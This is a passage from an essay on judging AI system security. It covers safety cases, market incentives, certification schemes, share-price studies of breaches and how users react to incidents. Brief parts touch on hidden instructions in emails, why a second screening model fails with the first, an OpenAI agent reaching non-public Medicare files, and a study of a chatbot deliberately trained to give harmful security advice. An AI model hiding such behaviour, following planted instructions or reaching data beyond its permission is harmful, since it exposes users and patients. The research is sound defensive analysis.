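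Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, raised a more general problem in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). His argument has three steps:

1. A breach shows that a system is insecure. No observation shows that a system is secure, because the first successful attack may come tomorrow.
2. Suppose someone claims that any system without a certain safeguard is insecure. To refute the claim, a critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks the safeguard. By the first step, no observation can identify one.
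3. New attacks can therefore give people a reason to add safeguards, but no observation can give them a reason to remove one. Mistaken requirements stay in place, and nobody has a systematic way to rank the safeguards by importance.

The first step supports the case against relying on a clean record, but the other two are a problem for anyone who asks for more assurance. A hospital might make its staff change their passwords every month. If no breach follows, the rule seems to have worked. If one does, the security team may ask for a change every two weeks. The hospital would not conclude from either result that the rule was useless.

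One reply is to make narrower claims. For example, a group of hospitals could introduce monthly password changes at some sites and not at others to test the claim that the changes halve the number of stolen accounts. Herley's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns claims about what security requires. The reply works well for common attacks such as password theft, but a trial for rare and disastrous attacks would have too little data, as with the 3/*n* bound.

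Defining security more exactly also helps. Once an organisation has stated a requirement and listed what an attacker can do, a proof can show that a design meets the requirement, and a single counterexample can show that it does not. People can then argue about the more specific question of whether the list matches real attackers.

In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to the view of science behind such complaints, arguing that scientists evaluate explanations in many ways, so security research can be scientific without a decisive refutation for every claim. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but Herley's practical worry remains, because a hospital can still accumulate expensive safeguards that nobody ever has grounds to drop.

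### What counts as better evidence

A buyer first needs a requirement that somebody could check. Papernot informally proposes that the model should do its intended task correctly on all valid inputs and do nothing else. The second condition rules out hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the training data. In 2018 nobody knew how to express this requirement precisely. Even the set of valid inputs is hard to define, since a developer can list the possible values of a pixel but not the combinations that make up a natural photograph.

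A requirement for a particular use can be more exact. The hospital, for example, might require that no text in an uploaded document can cause the assistant to send a patient's record outside the care team.

The hospital must then decide which attackers the requirement covers. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes threat models for this purpose. A threat model sets out which parts of the system are open to attack, the attacker's goals and knowledge, and which data the attacker can read or change. The worst case is an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal parameters. If a system withstands that attacker, its security does not depend on keeping its design secret.

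#### Guarantees and their limits

Some guarantees cover every attack within a stated limit. Differential privacy, for example, limits the influence of any single training record. Researchers can also prove, for some image classifiers, that no pixel changes below a certain size will alter the label.

That second guarantee does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. Papernot notes that limits of this kind make sense only for images, so they do not help against an instruction hidden in an email.

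More generally, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the product in use. The proof may also contain a mistake. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that the tools for such proofs had improved, but that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

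Designers can reduce how much of a system needs a guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting critical functions into small, simple subsystems and keeping safety or security monitors as independent of the main system as possible. The hospital could place an ordinary program between the assistant and the mail server to block every message to an address outside the care team. Engineers can check a short program thoroughly, whereas nobody can predict everything the language model might write. The program would not stop the assistant from sending the wrong patient's record to someone on the team, so that risk needs separate evidence.

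Using a second AI model to screen an assistant's work is less reassuring than the two models' separate failure rates suggest. Suppose the assistant obeys 1 in 100 hidden instructions and the screening model misses 1 in 100 bad messages. The combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the models fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

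#### Independent testing

Outside testers can supply a known number of serious attacks, which the everyday record lacks. Their report is most useful if it includes who they were, how long they tried and what access they had. Failing to break in after two days with no inside information is much weaker evidence of security than failing after three months with the full design.

Tests can now run for far longer than in 1993, because computers are faster and engineers can simulate a system's working conditions. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the results does so correctly. A tester who counts leaked records, for example, may miss one that the assistant has paraphrased.

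### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, with evidence for each step. Waymo's definition includes an explanation of the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the results of the tests. For the hospital, the main claim might be that uploaded text cannot cause the assistant to send a record outside the care team. The argument could divide it like this:

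| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The mail filter blocks every outside address. | A code review, a proof or exhaustive tests | The tested version differs from the one in use. |
| The assistant has no other way to send data. | A list of its permissions and an attempted break-in | Somebody later connects it to a calendar that outsiders can read. |
| The list of care team members is correct. | A regular comparison with staff records | A doctor changes jobs and stays on the list. |
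| Staff will notice if any of this stops being true. | Alarms, drills and the record of past incidents | Nobody reads the alarms at night. |

The track record is useful in the last row because one incident can show that a supporting claim is false and where the hospital should look for the problem, even though a clean record cannot prove the main claim.

Writing down the assumptions also limits how much anyone can honestly claim. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious calculation that treats the system as certain to fail whenever an assumption is wrong. Then

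P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption is wrong)

Suppose the tests and proofs support a failure rate of one in a million, but the hospital thinks there is a 2% chance that its staff list is wrong in a way that matters. By this calculation, the hospital can claim a failure rate no lower than about 2%. It might reduce that figure by spending an afternoon correcting the staff list, but better proofs about the mail filter would hardly change it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that if they rewrote their original paper, the main change would be more emphasis on this kind of doubt.

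The usual alternative is to check that a developer has followed a list of good practices. Civil aviation took this approach to software because its experts had concluded that the available methods could not reliably measure failure rates as low as regulators required. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary, regulators required a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove that software met it, accepted another, insufficient method of certification.

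Good practice probably helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much. The same criticism applies to a safety case, however well organised, if its evidence consists mainly of procedures that the developer followed.

### Practice in medical devices and frontier AI

Medical device regulation already requires more than a clean record. Since 2023, American law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the software components. They must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance of the device's security. The FDA's guidance recommends threat modeling and penetration testing, and reporting details such as the testers' independence and how long they worked.

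The FDA also partly addresses the problem of updates by letting the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a plan that describes future changes to the model and how the maker will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The evidence then covers a method for changing the device as well as the version that the FDA first examined, but it cannot cover changes that nobody anticipated.

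Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to use similar methods. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. The company still writes and judges the safety case itself.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for developers of the most capable models to have independent evaluators assess those models. It allows exceptions, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception points to a practical difficulty, since a requirement for independent scrutiny is of limited use if few people can provide it. Buyers also need some way to judge the auditors. California's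 AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct.

These measures let a buyer conclude different things. A hospital that buys a regulated device knows that an outside authority has examined security evidence for that type of product. If the hospital instead builds its own assistant on a general-purpose model, it may have a developer's report on the model, but it would need its own security argument for its patients, permissions and mail server, which the report did not cover.

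### Cost, coverage and who can read it

All of this takes money and time, and waiting can do harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can wrongly suggest that driverless cars are no better than human drivers, in which case people would keep dying in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make mistakes, so a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the overall risk. A sensitive use therefore does not always need an extremely low failure rate. The hospital should compare the assistant with the way its staff handle records now, including errors such as faxes sent to wrong numbers.

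An organization can reduce the evidence it needs about a system by limiting the damage a failure could do. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a hospital could let an AI assistant draft letters but require a member of staff to send them. It would then need less evidence about the assistant, though it would need some evidence that the staff read the letters.

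Another option is to begin with a small trial and looser requirements. Kalra and Paddock favour pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a system might enter service under less strict requirements, if people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and do not stretch the technical evidence to justify it. In a security trial, a low number of attacks in the early months should count as only weak evidence that the system is secure.

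Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development process and a long clean test together justify only modestly more confidence in a product than either does alone. The gain may be smaller still against an adaptive attacker, since neither kind of evidence covers methods of attack that nobody has thought of. It is therefore easier to justify asking for more than a clean record than to show that any particular extra evidence is enough.

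The remaining objection is that patients cannot read a safety case. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a system which resists attacks can inspire users' trust in its security, but a patient cannot see that resistance directly. She depends on the hospital's security staff, a regulator or an auditor to examine the evidence for her. They can give her their conclusion in a certificate she can understand, although certificates can mislead. This works only if the people who check the evidence can see all of it, including the assumptions and the failed tests. If the provider gives them only a summary, both they and the patient have to take the provider's word for the rest.

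## The view that users cannot or will not act on the record

A bad security record gives a provider a reason to improve only if customers respond by leaving, paying less, or trusting the product with less of their data. Some economists and security researchers expect most customers to do none of these things, so a provider could neglect security, suffer breaches and keep its business. If they are right, even a complete record would do little to make providers more careful.

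### Hidden quality

The economic argument begins with Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know how good each car is and buyers do not. Buyers judge by the average quality, so a good car sells for the same price as a bad one, and owners of good cars keep them. That lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

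In Akerlof's model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners sell if the price is at least their car's quality, and buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2, so they are worth only ¾*p* to a buyer. Because they are worth less than the price at any price, nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

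*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) used this reasoning to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. It also applies to AI services. Suppose two suppliers sell equally useful office assistants to the same number of customers. The careful supplier has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and the careless one has a 5% chance. If a breach costs each of the supplier's users $1,000, the expected annual loss per user is $10 with the careful supplier and $50 with the careless one.

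Without any risk of a breach, the assistant would be worth $130 a year to a user. Buyers who cannot tell the suppliers apart expect to lose $30 on average, so they pay both of them $100:

| Per user, per year | Careful supplier | Careless supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of running the service | $60 | $60 |
| Cost of extra security | $30 | $0 |
| Profit | $10 | $40 |

The careful supplier would do better to stop spending on security. Buyers would eventually notice that breaches had become more common and would pay only $80, but each supplier would still earn $20. If buyers could see how secure each product was, both suppliers could offer good security, charge $120 and earn $30.

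The extra security is worth buying, since it costs $30 and saves the user $40. But it raises the average, and therefore the price each supplier receives, by $20. The careful supplier loses $10, while its rival gains $20 without spending anything. Akerlof argued more generally that when buyers judge by an average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the sellers as a group.

A track record should help a buyer judge a supplier's hidden quality, but she learns slowly from a clean one. The careful supplier has a 95% chance of going five years without a breach, and the careless one 77%. After five clean years, a buyer who started out 50% confident that she had chosen the careful supplier should therefore be only 55% confident. A breach in the first year would be much stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely at the careless supplier.

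The argument also assumes that suppliers know how good their own security is. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) suggests instead that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. It discusses research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The post accepts that this does not settle the disagreement. If sellers are ignorant too, making them disclose what they know would achieve less, and independent testing would matter more.

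### Switching costs and dependence

Akerlof noted that a brand name gives customers a way to retaliate, because they can buy less from a company that disappoints them. But leaving costs the customer something. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a company's customers should equal what it would cost them all to switch to a competitor. If switching is expensive, a provider can therefore treat customers worse before they leave.

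In the example, a customer who moves from the careless supplier to the careful one saves $40 a year in expected losses. If retraining staff, moving stored conversations and reconnecting other software costs $150 per user, the move takes almost four years to pay for itself. The careful supplier might have become careless by then. Leaving after a breach also doesn't recover the leaked data.

Anderson describes companies that deliberately raise switching costs, for instance by making their systems incompatible with a competitor's. He also argues that releasing a product early and fixing it later can be rational, because the first supplier to win customers has a large advantage. Those customers may depend on the product before it has a security record.

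This mechanism is weaker for casual users. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe can try another in a minute, but a law firm that has connected an assistant to its case files cannot switch that quickly.

### When users stop checking

Even users who could easily leave must first find out that they should. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between users and the companies that create AI systems. It treats trust as checking less often, which is closer to what Lee and See would call reliance.

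Each creator supplies either a safe system, which costs it an extra *c*, or an unsafe one, which exposes it to a penalty *v*. Users have five strategies:

- Always use the system and never check it.
- Never use it.
- Check every time, and stop using the system if it proves unsafe.
- Check every time until the system has been safe for several rounds in a row, then only occasionally.
- Check every time until the system has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then stay away and check only occasionally whether it has improved.

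A safe system gives the user a benefit *b*, and each check costs her ε. An unsafe system gives her μ*b*, where μ is negative if the system does more harm than good. Over *r* rounds, her average payoffs under the simplest strategies are:

| User's strategy | If the creator is safe | If the creator is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Use without checking | *b* | μ*b* |
| Never use | 0 | 0 |
| Check every time | *b* − ε | μ*b*/*r* − ε |

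The last entry contains μ*b*/*r* because a user who checks suffers the harm only once before she stops using the system.

In each round that somebody uses its system, a creator earns *B* − *c* if the system is safe and *B* − *v* if it is unsafe. If the user checks every time, an unsafe creator earns *B* − *v* in the first round and nothing afterwards.

If every creator is safe, checking is a waste of money. More generally, let *u* be the share of creators that are unsafe, and suppose that their systems do harm. These payoffs imply that using a system without checking is better than checking every time if

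ε > *u* × |μ|*b* × (1 − 1/*r*)

The right-hand side is the expected harm that checking would prevent. In their simulations, Bashir and colleagues set *b* = 4, μ = −0.2 and *r* = 10, so checking prevents a loss of 0.72 if the creator is unsafe. A check that costs 0.1 is worthwhile only if more than about 14% of creators are unsafe, and one that costs 0.5 only if more than about 69% are. A check that costs 1 is never worthwhile, and a user who suspects the creator is better off staying away.

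Once users stop checking, a creator earns *B* − *c* from a safe system and *B* − *v* from an unsafe one, so it will keep its system safe only if the penalty *v* exceeds the cost of safety *c*.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated how behaviour changes as users and creators copy the most successful strategies. They set the penalty at 0.1, well below the safety cost of 0.5. When the checking cost was low, users stayed wary and all the creators became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled: users relaxed when creators were safe, creators took advantage, and users became wary again. At a checking cost of 1, most users began by using the systems without checking, creators stopped making them safe, and users then abandoned the technology.

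This result is theoretical, with no data on real users. The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the creator is safe. Individual users of AI services can rarely see a provider's security weaknesses, so they are probably closer to the case where checking is hard.

### One reputation for the whole industry

Users may also blame the wrong company. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that people treat "AI" as a single category, partly because headlines attribute one company's failure to "AI". According to Trent, a company that invests heavily in reliability then loses customers when a competitor's failure makes the news. This is an opinion piece, and Trent gives no sources for most of its survey figures.

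If he is right, the effect on incentives could be large. Suppose an incident costs the industry $100 million in lost sales, split evenly among five providers. The provider responsible loses $20 million, so it has reason to spend only a fifth of what prevention is worth to the industry. The other four each lose the same amount, though they could not have prevented the incident.

An industry can still suffer severely from a shared reputation. According to an opinion article in IPS Journal, Germany shut down all its nuclear power plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The article also reports that the share of Americans who believed genetically modified food was safe had fallen to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it was. The risk of such a reaction gives AI companies a common interest in preventing disasters, but each would still prefer its competitors to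 pay for prevention.

### Certificates instead of checks

People who cannot check a provider themselves may look for a seal from somebody who has. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested how well such seals worked on websites. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each registration form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer, scanned them for spyware, and checked sites for scams, excessive pop-ups and attempts to exploit the visitor's browser.

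Edelman compared popular sites that had a certificate from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, with popular sites that did not. Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of about 528,000 uncertified sites. A certificate should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites. Here, 0.17% of the good sites had one, compared with 0.38% of the bad ones.

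Edelman's explanation was that untrustworthy sites were especially likely to seek a seal, and that TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and was paid only when it granted a certificate. Since January 2003 it had received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices. The problem seems to have grown over time. Edelman judged members by their later behaviour and found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were untrustworthy.

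TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling a site untrustworthy, and Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A strict test alone would not explain the gap between certified and uncertified sites, because both faced the same test. The gap also remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms and downloads, so it would not be explained just by certified sites having more of them to fail on.

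A more serious difficulty is that TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy and did not restrict software downloads, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that visitors do not know what the rules cover and take a seal as a general sign of good practice.

BBBOnLine, a competing certifier that examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites failed, although the number is too small to rule out chance. But its checks were slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

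Anderson saw a similar problem in the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating security products. Vendors pay the evaluators, so they can shop around for one that asks fewer questions. A certificate for an AI service could be unreliable for the same reason if the provider chooses and pays the assessor.

### What share prices suggest

Share prices give a rough measure of what a breach costs a company, since they reflect what investors expect it to lose in fines, lawsuits and customers. Researchers calculate how far the share's return differs from what its usual relationship to the market would predict:

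abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

They estimate α and β from the share's behaviour over the months before the announcement.

*Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) applied this method to 79 exposures of personal data between 2000 and early 2006. The companies lost an average of 0.41% of their value on the day of the announcement and 0.58% over two days. Over three days, the loss was no longer statistically significant. After ten days, the average was a gain of 1.3%, which was not significant either.

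One of the worst cases followed a similar path over a longer period. ChoicePoint, a company that sold consumer data, let criminals obtain the credit reports of more than 163,000 people. Its share price fell 18% within a few weeks but had recovered a year later. It also paid $15 million in penalties, compared with earnings of $143 million in 2005.

Other studies report different effect sizes. *Investigating the Impact of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches on Organizational Performance* (2007) lists a 2004 study in which Cavusoglu and colleagues examined 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001. The breached companies' shares fell by an average of 2.1% within two days, while shares of internet security companies rose.

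*Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* found no significant loss overall, but larger falls during the dot-com boom than afterwards. This difference might explain why the figure from Cavusoglu and colleagues is so high. *The Impact of Virus Attack Announcements on the Market Value of Firms* (Hovav and D'Arcy, 2004) found that investors generally did not penalise companies hit by viruses.

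Later evidence also suggests that the losses are temporary. *Do security breaches matter?* covers breaches from 2005 to 2017. Returns were negative before the media reported a breach, probably because information had leaked. They were positive afterwards, and often more than made up for the earlier loss.

A loss of about half a percent that disappears within days is a weak reason to spend more on security, but some losses were heavier than this average. In the nine cases where Acquisti and colleagues knew that a breach had affected more than 500,000 people, the average first-day fall was 2.7%. Retailers lost 1.6% on average, while financial companies lost nothing. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this is because customers can change shops more easily than banks. That would fit the argument about switching costs, but the difference between industries was not significant once they controlled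 for other factors.

These studies measure investors' expectations about ordinary companies, mostly before anyone sold AI assistants to the public. They do not measure what customers did. Researchers have studied that more directly after events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data.

### Who might punish on users' behalf

A user may not need to read the record if somebody else reads it for her. Breach-notification laws make companies report incidents they might otherwise have kept quiet. In Acquisti and colleagues' sample, the number of reported breaches rose from 3 in 2004 to 51 in 2005, which they attribute to a California reporting law rather than to an increase in actual breaches.

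Professional buyers can also afford to check. A $50,000 security review is far too expensive for one person, but for a hospital group with 10,000 staff it comes to $5 each. If the group uses the review to choose the careful supplier in the earlier example over the careless one, it saves $40 per person every year. Providers might then improve security for everyone to keep a few large customers, if those customers do choose on this basis. Anderson is doubtful, because managers often buy from a big-name supplier to protect themselves from blame.

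Press coverage makes checking even easier, since a headline takes seconds to read. Companies may also lose market value because of how they handle a breach. Gatzlaff and McCullough, in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, studied 77 breaches between 2004 and 2006 and found that share prices fell more when companies were less forthcoming about the details.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody will read the record. It is less convincing about switching costs, because a law firm that learns of a breach from the newspaper still has to move its case files to change providers. It also depends on the press naming the provider responsible instead of blaming AI in general.

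### Regulation, liability and internal controls

People who doubt that customers will punish bad security want others to do it. A regulator can require a minimum level of security, so that a careful supplier no longer competes with one that spends nothing on it. Bashir and colleagues recommend penalties larger than the cost of safety, and enough transparency to keep the cost of checking low. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, or publishing the complaints they receive.

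*Security Economics*, Anderson's later history of the field, reports that the European Union has adopted some studies of this kind as policy. In 2001, however, Anderson was not optimistic about regulation. He expected businesses and governments to create two new perverse incentives for each one regulators removed.

An organisation can also protect itself with internal controls. The hospital's mail filter blocks messages to outsiders whether or not the supplier fears losing customers. Limits on what an assistant may read or send also work regardless of the supplier's motives. These controls do not protect data stored on the supplier's servers.

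Liability changes the supplier's incentives directly. Anderson compares how countries handled disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the banks in those countries became careless. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud. The argument about incentives predicts this result, though a comparison of a few countries cannot rule out other causes.

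The two suppliers in the earlier example would behave differently if they had to pay for their customers' losses. The careless one would expect to pay $50 per user each year, and the careful one $10 in losses plus $30 for security. Taking care would be $10 cheaper, even if buyers could not see the difference.

Liability encourages care only if customers recover most of what they lose. If they recover a share *q*, carelessness costs the supplier 50*q* and care costs it 30 + 10*q*, so care is cheaper only when *q* is above 75%. A customer cannot claim for a breach that nobody detected, or for stolen data that she cannot trace to a particular supplier. Liability therefore also depends on a good record of breaches, though a court, rather than a customer, must find it convincing.

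## Whether incidents change what individual users think and do

Researchers have studied whether customers react to a breach, and for how long, by surveying them or tracking their behaviour after incidents at a social network, a retailer and a dating site. The evidence about AI systems mostly concerns a different situation, in which people use a compromised system without being told it is compromised.

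### Facebook users after Cambridge Analytica

About 270,000 Facebook users logged in to a personality quiz built to gather data for Cambridge Analytica. The app also collected their friends' profiles without asking, for a total of 87 million records. Newspapers broke the story in March 2018, and in April Facebook put up a page where users could check whether the app had taken their data. The breach was widely known by then, but only some people learned that it had affected them.

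Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, used this to compare victims with non-victims. They surveyed 380 American users just before Facebook began to notify people, and again about two weeks afterwards. By the second survey, 104 of them knew that they were victims and 276 knew that they were not. The effect of being a victim is then

effect = (change among victims) − (change among non-victims)

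The method measures only the extra effect of finding out that the breach affected you, because any drop in trust that news coverage causes equally in everyone cancels out.

The changes on seven-point scales were:

| | Non-victims | Victims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to keep using Facebook | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Trust in Facebook | +0.01 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Sense that Facebook had broken its obligations | −0.46 | +0.12 | +0.58 |
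| Feelings of violation | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.41 |
| Sense of belonging on the network | +0.08 | −0.28 | −0.36 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but the effect on trust is less than a quarter of a point. The difference arose because non-victims calmed down over those two weeks, while victims' feelings of violation hardly changed.

The effect on people's intention to stay was even less general. Of the 104 victims, 77 had lost their data through a friend and 27 had logged in to the quiz themselves. The effect disappeared when Schlackl and colleagues left out those 27. Users who had been through an earlier breach reacted at least as strongly as other users in most of their attitudes, but only users with no such experience became less inclined to stay.

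Six months later, 183 of the participants answered a third survey, and the differences between victims and non-victims were no longer significant. Victims' trust had moved 0.11 points more favourably than non-victims' since the first survey (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to +0.4), so a drop as large as the original one had probably not lasted. The evidence is weaker that victims no longer felt more strongly than non-victims that Facebook had broken its obligations, because that interval, about −0.2 to +0.8, still includes the original effect. Only 52 victims remained in the sample, too few to rule out a lasting grievance.

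The study also cannot show whether trust returned to its pre-scandal level, because the first survey took place about three weeks after the story broke. At that point, users' average trust in Facebook was 3.6, below the middle of the scale, but they still planned to keep using it, with an average intention of 4.8.

### Why the reaction faded

Schlackl and colleagues considered two explanations. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding an attitude that conflicts with one's behaviour. A user who dislikes Facebook but cannot leave without losing touch with her friends may talk herself into disliking it less. The other is self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from what they do. The same user might notice that she still opens Facebook every morning and conclude that she cannot have been very upset.

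To test these explanations, Schlackl and colleagues asked 653 people to imagine a breach at a fictitious network called SocialNet. Some read that most of their friends were only on SocialNet and that they had a lot of content there. Others read that their friends used various networks. Everyone answered the same questions again a few days later.

The locked-in participants were much more willing to stay, by 1.21 points, and trusted SocialNet more, by 0.45 points. They also reported more inner conflict, which fits cognitive dissonance. But the reaction faded mainly among participants who were free to leave. Their feelings of violation fell by 0.25 points and their willingness to stay rose by 0.22, while the locked-in participants' feelings of violation stayed about the same. Trust barely changed in either group.

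Sabherwal (2026), one of the co-authors, warns managers in *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* not to mistake continued use for renewed confidence, since people may stay because of high switching costs and inertia. The experiment supports the warning but complicates the explanation. Lock-in made people think better of SocialNet from the beginning, and it did not make their anger fade.

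The experiment is also weak evidence about long periods. Participants who were told that six months had passed were actually invited back after ten days, and their attitudes had changed no more than those of participants who were told that a week had passed.

Another co-author, Hartmut Höhle, says in the University of Mannheim's summary that companies and regulators should not treat the results as a "free pass", though a provider that saw only its user numbers might well do so.

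### Customers who stay but hold back

People can also stay with a service and trust it with less. Schlackl and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier articles on reactions to breaches, and several of them describe this:

- After a breach at a retailer, Janakiraman and others (2018) found that affected customers spent less and moved to different shopping channels. The changes were short-lived.
- Customers of Zomato, a food delivery company, made fewer digital payments and paid in cash more often.
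- Users of an internet auction site became more likely to switch to a competitor, and also more likely to give false information.

A Zomato customer who switches to paying in cash can keep ordering dinner without giving the company her card details, so the company could not tell from the number of orders that she had become more cautious. An AI provider could miss the same change if users kept asking its assistant for recipes but stopped uploading contracts or disconnected it from their email.

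Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, found a similar reaction to a breach at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Users searched and messaged less and became notably more likely to delete their photos, as Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) reported from an early version of the study. Deleting a photo limits what a later intruder can find, though it can't undo the earlier leak.

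The Ashley Madison breach was so widely publicised that there was no obvious group of unaffected users to compare with, so Turjeman and Feinberg used people who had joined the site at a different time. The two groups' behaviour came from different periods, so one group's reaction could not influence the other's. Users exposed to the breach could still influence each other. If half of them stop writing, the rest have fewer messages to answer, even if the breach did not bother them.

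These studies measure different things, so their differing results are not surprising. Schlackl and colleagues asked Facebook users about their attitudes, while the studies of the retailer and the dating site recorded behaviour. The type of data involved matters too, since a list of liked pages is less sensitive than evidence of an affair. Customers can also change shops more easily than a group of friends can change social networks.

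The studies also differ in who took part. Some cover people whose data was stolen, and others cover customers who might have been affected or members of the public who only read about the breach. Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Reactions to data breaches that pose (no) risk*, point out that the research generally does not distinguish customers at risk from non-customers who are not. Many experiments ask participants to imagine that they are victims, and these experiments produced larger effects than the real breach at Facebook.

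When an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal, ordinary ChatGPT users lost nothing. Their position was much like that of the Facebook users who learned that the app had not taken their data, and whose feelings of violation faded within weeks. If ChatGPT users react the same way, an incident that harms a third party will have little lasting effect on them, however serious it is as evidence about the provider. A leak of their own conversations might affect them more.

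### Using a chatbot while it is compromised

Before an incident is announced, users can react to it only if they notice that something is wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that users' trust can help security by leading them to respond appropriately to attacks, but this also depends on users recognising an attack.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested this with 15 people who were not security professionals. The researchers asked participants to set up a work laptop with the help of a new cybersecurity chatbot, which they said the participants were evaluating. For the first three of five tasks, the chatbot used a model the researchers had trained to give sound advice. For the last two, it used a model they had trained to give harmful advice with plausible-sounding reasons. The order of the tasks varied so that each task came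 up with both models.

This is how participants rated the compromised chatbot:

| Task | Harmful advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or wait as long as possible before locking | 1 | 5 |

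Participants trusted the sound chatbot in 34 of 42 ratings and the compromised one in 11 of 28. They were most suspicious when they could see the danger, as with a laptop that never locks. Running more than one antivirus program at once can cause problems, but the advice to do so was more convincing because it resembled common sense that one program may catch a virus another misses.

People often followed the advice despite doubting it. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them for lack of experience with firewalls. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reasons for its password advice, then made a password from the names of a person and a pet.

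Lit and colleagues give two inconsistent counts of how often participants followed harmful advice. In their introduction, they report that eight people followed all of it and four followed some of it. Each participant had two tasks with harmful advice, so that makes 20 of the 30 tasks, but they give 16 in their discussion. On either count, it happened in more than half of the tasks.

None of the participants reported suspecting that anyone had tampered with the chatbot. They tended to attribute the problems they noticed to the limits of chatbots. One guessed that it was trying to maximise the waiting time and had forgotten about security. Participants also judged the chatbot by how well it guided them around Windows. One raised their rating from two to three out of five after it recommended disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the settings were correct. An attacker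 could exploit this by making a compromised assistant especially good at routine help.

The study probably overstates how much people would rely on such a chatbot at work. Participants had no internet access and could not ask a colleague, so their alternatives were to guess or to leave the task unfinished. They also used a laboratory laptop, where a bad password could not hurt them. With 15 people, the exact proportions mean little. But relying on a chatbot could do more harm at work, where a new employee may also have nobody to ask when she needs to configure a firewall.

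Professionals can be misled too. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Oh and others with 30 professional developers, in which those who used a poisoned coding tool were more likely to write insecure code.

### Wrong answers with good explanations

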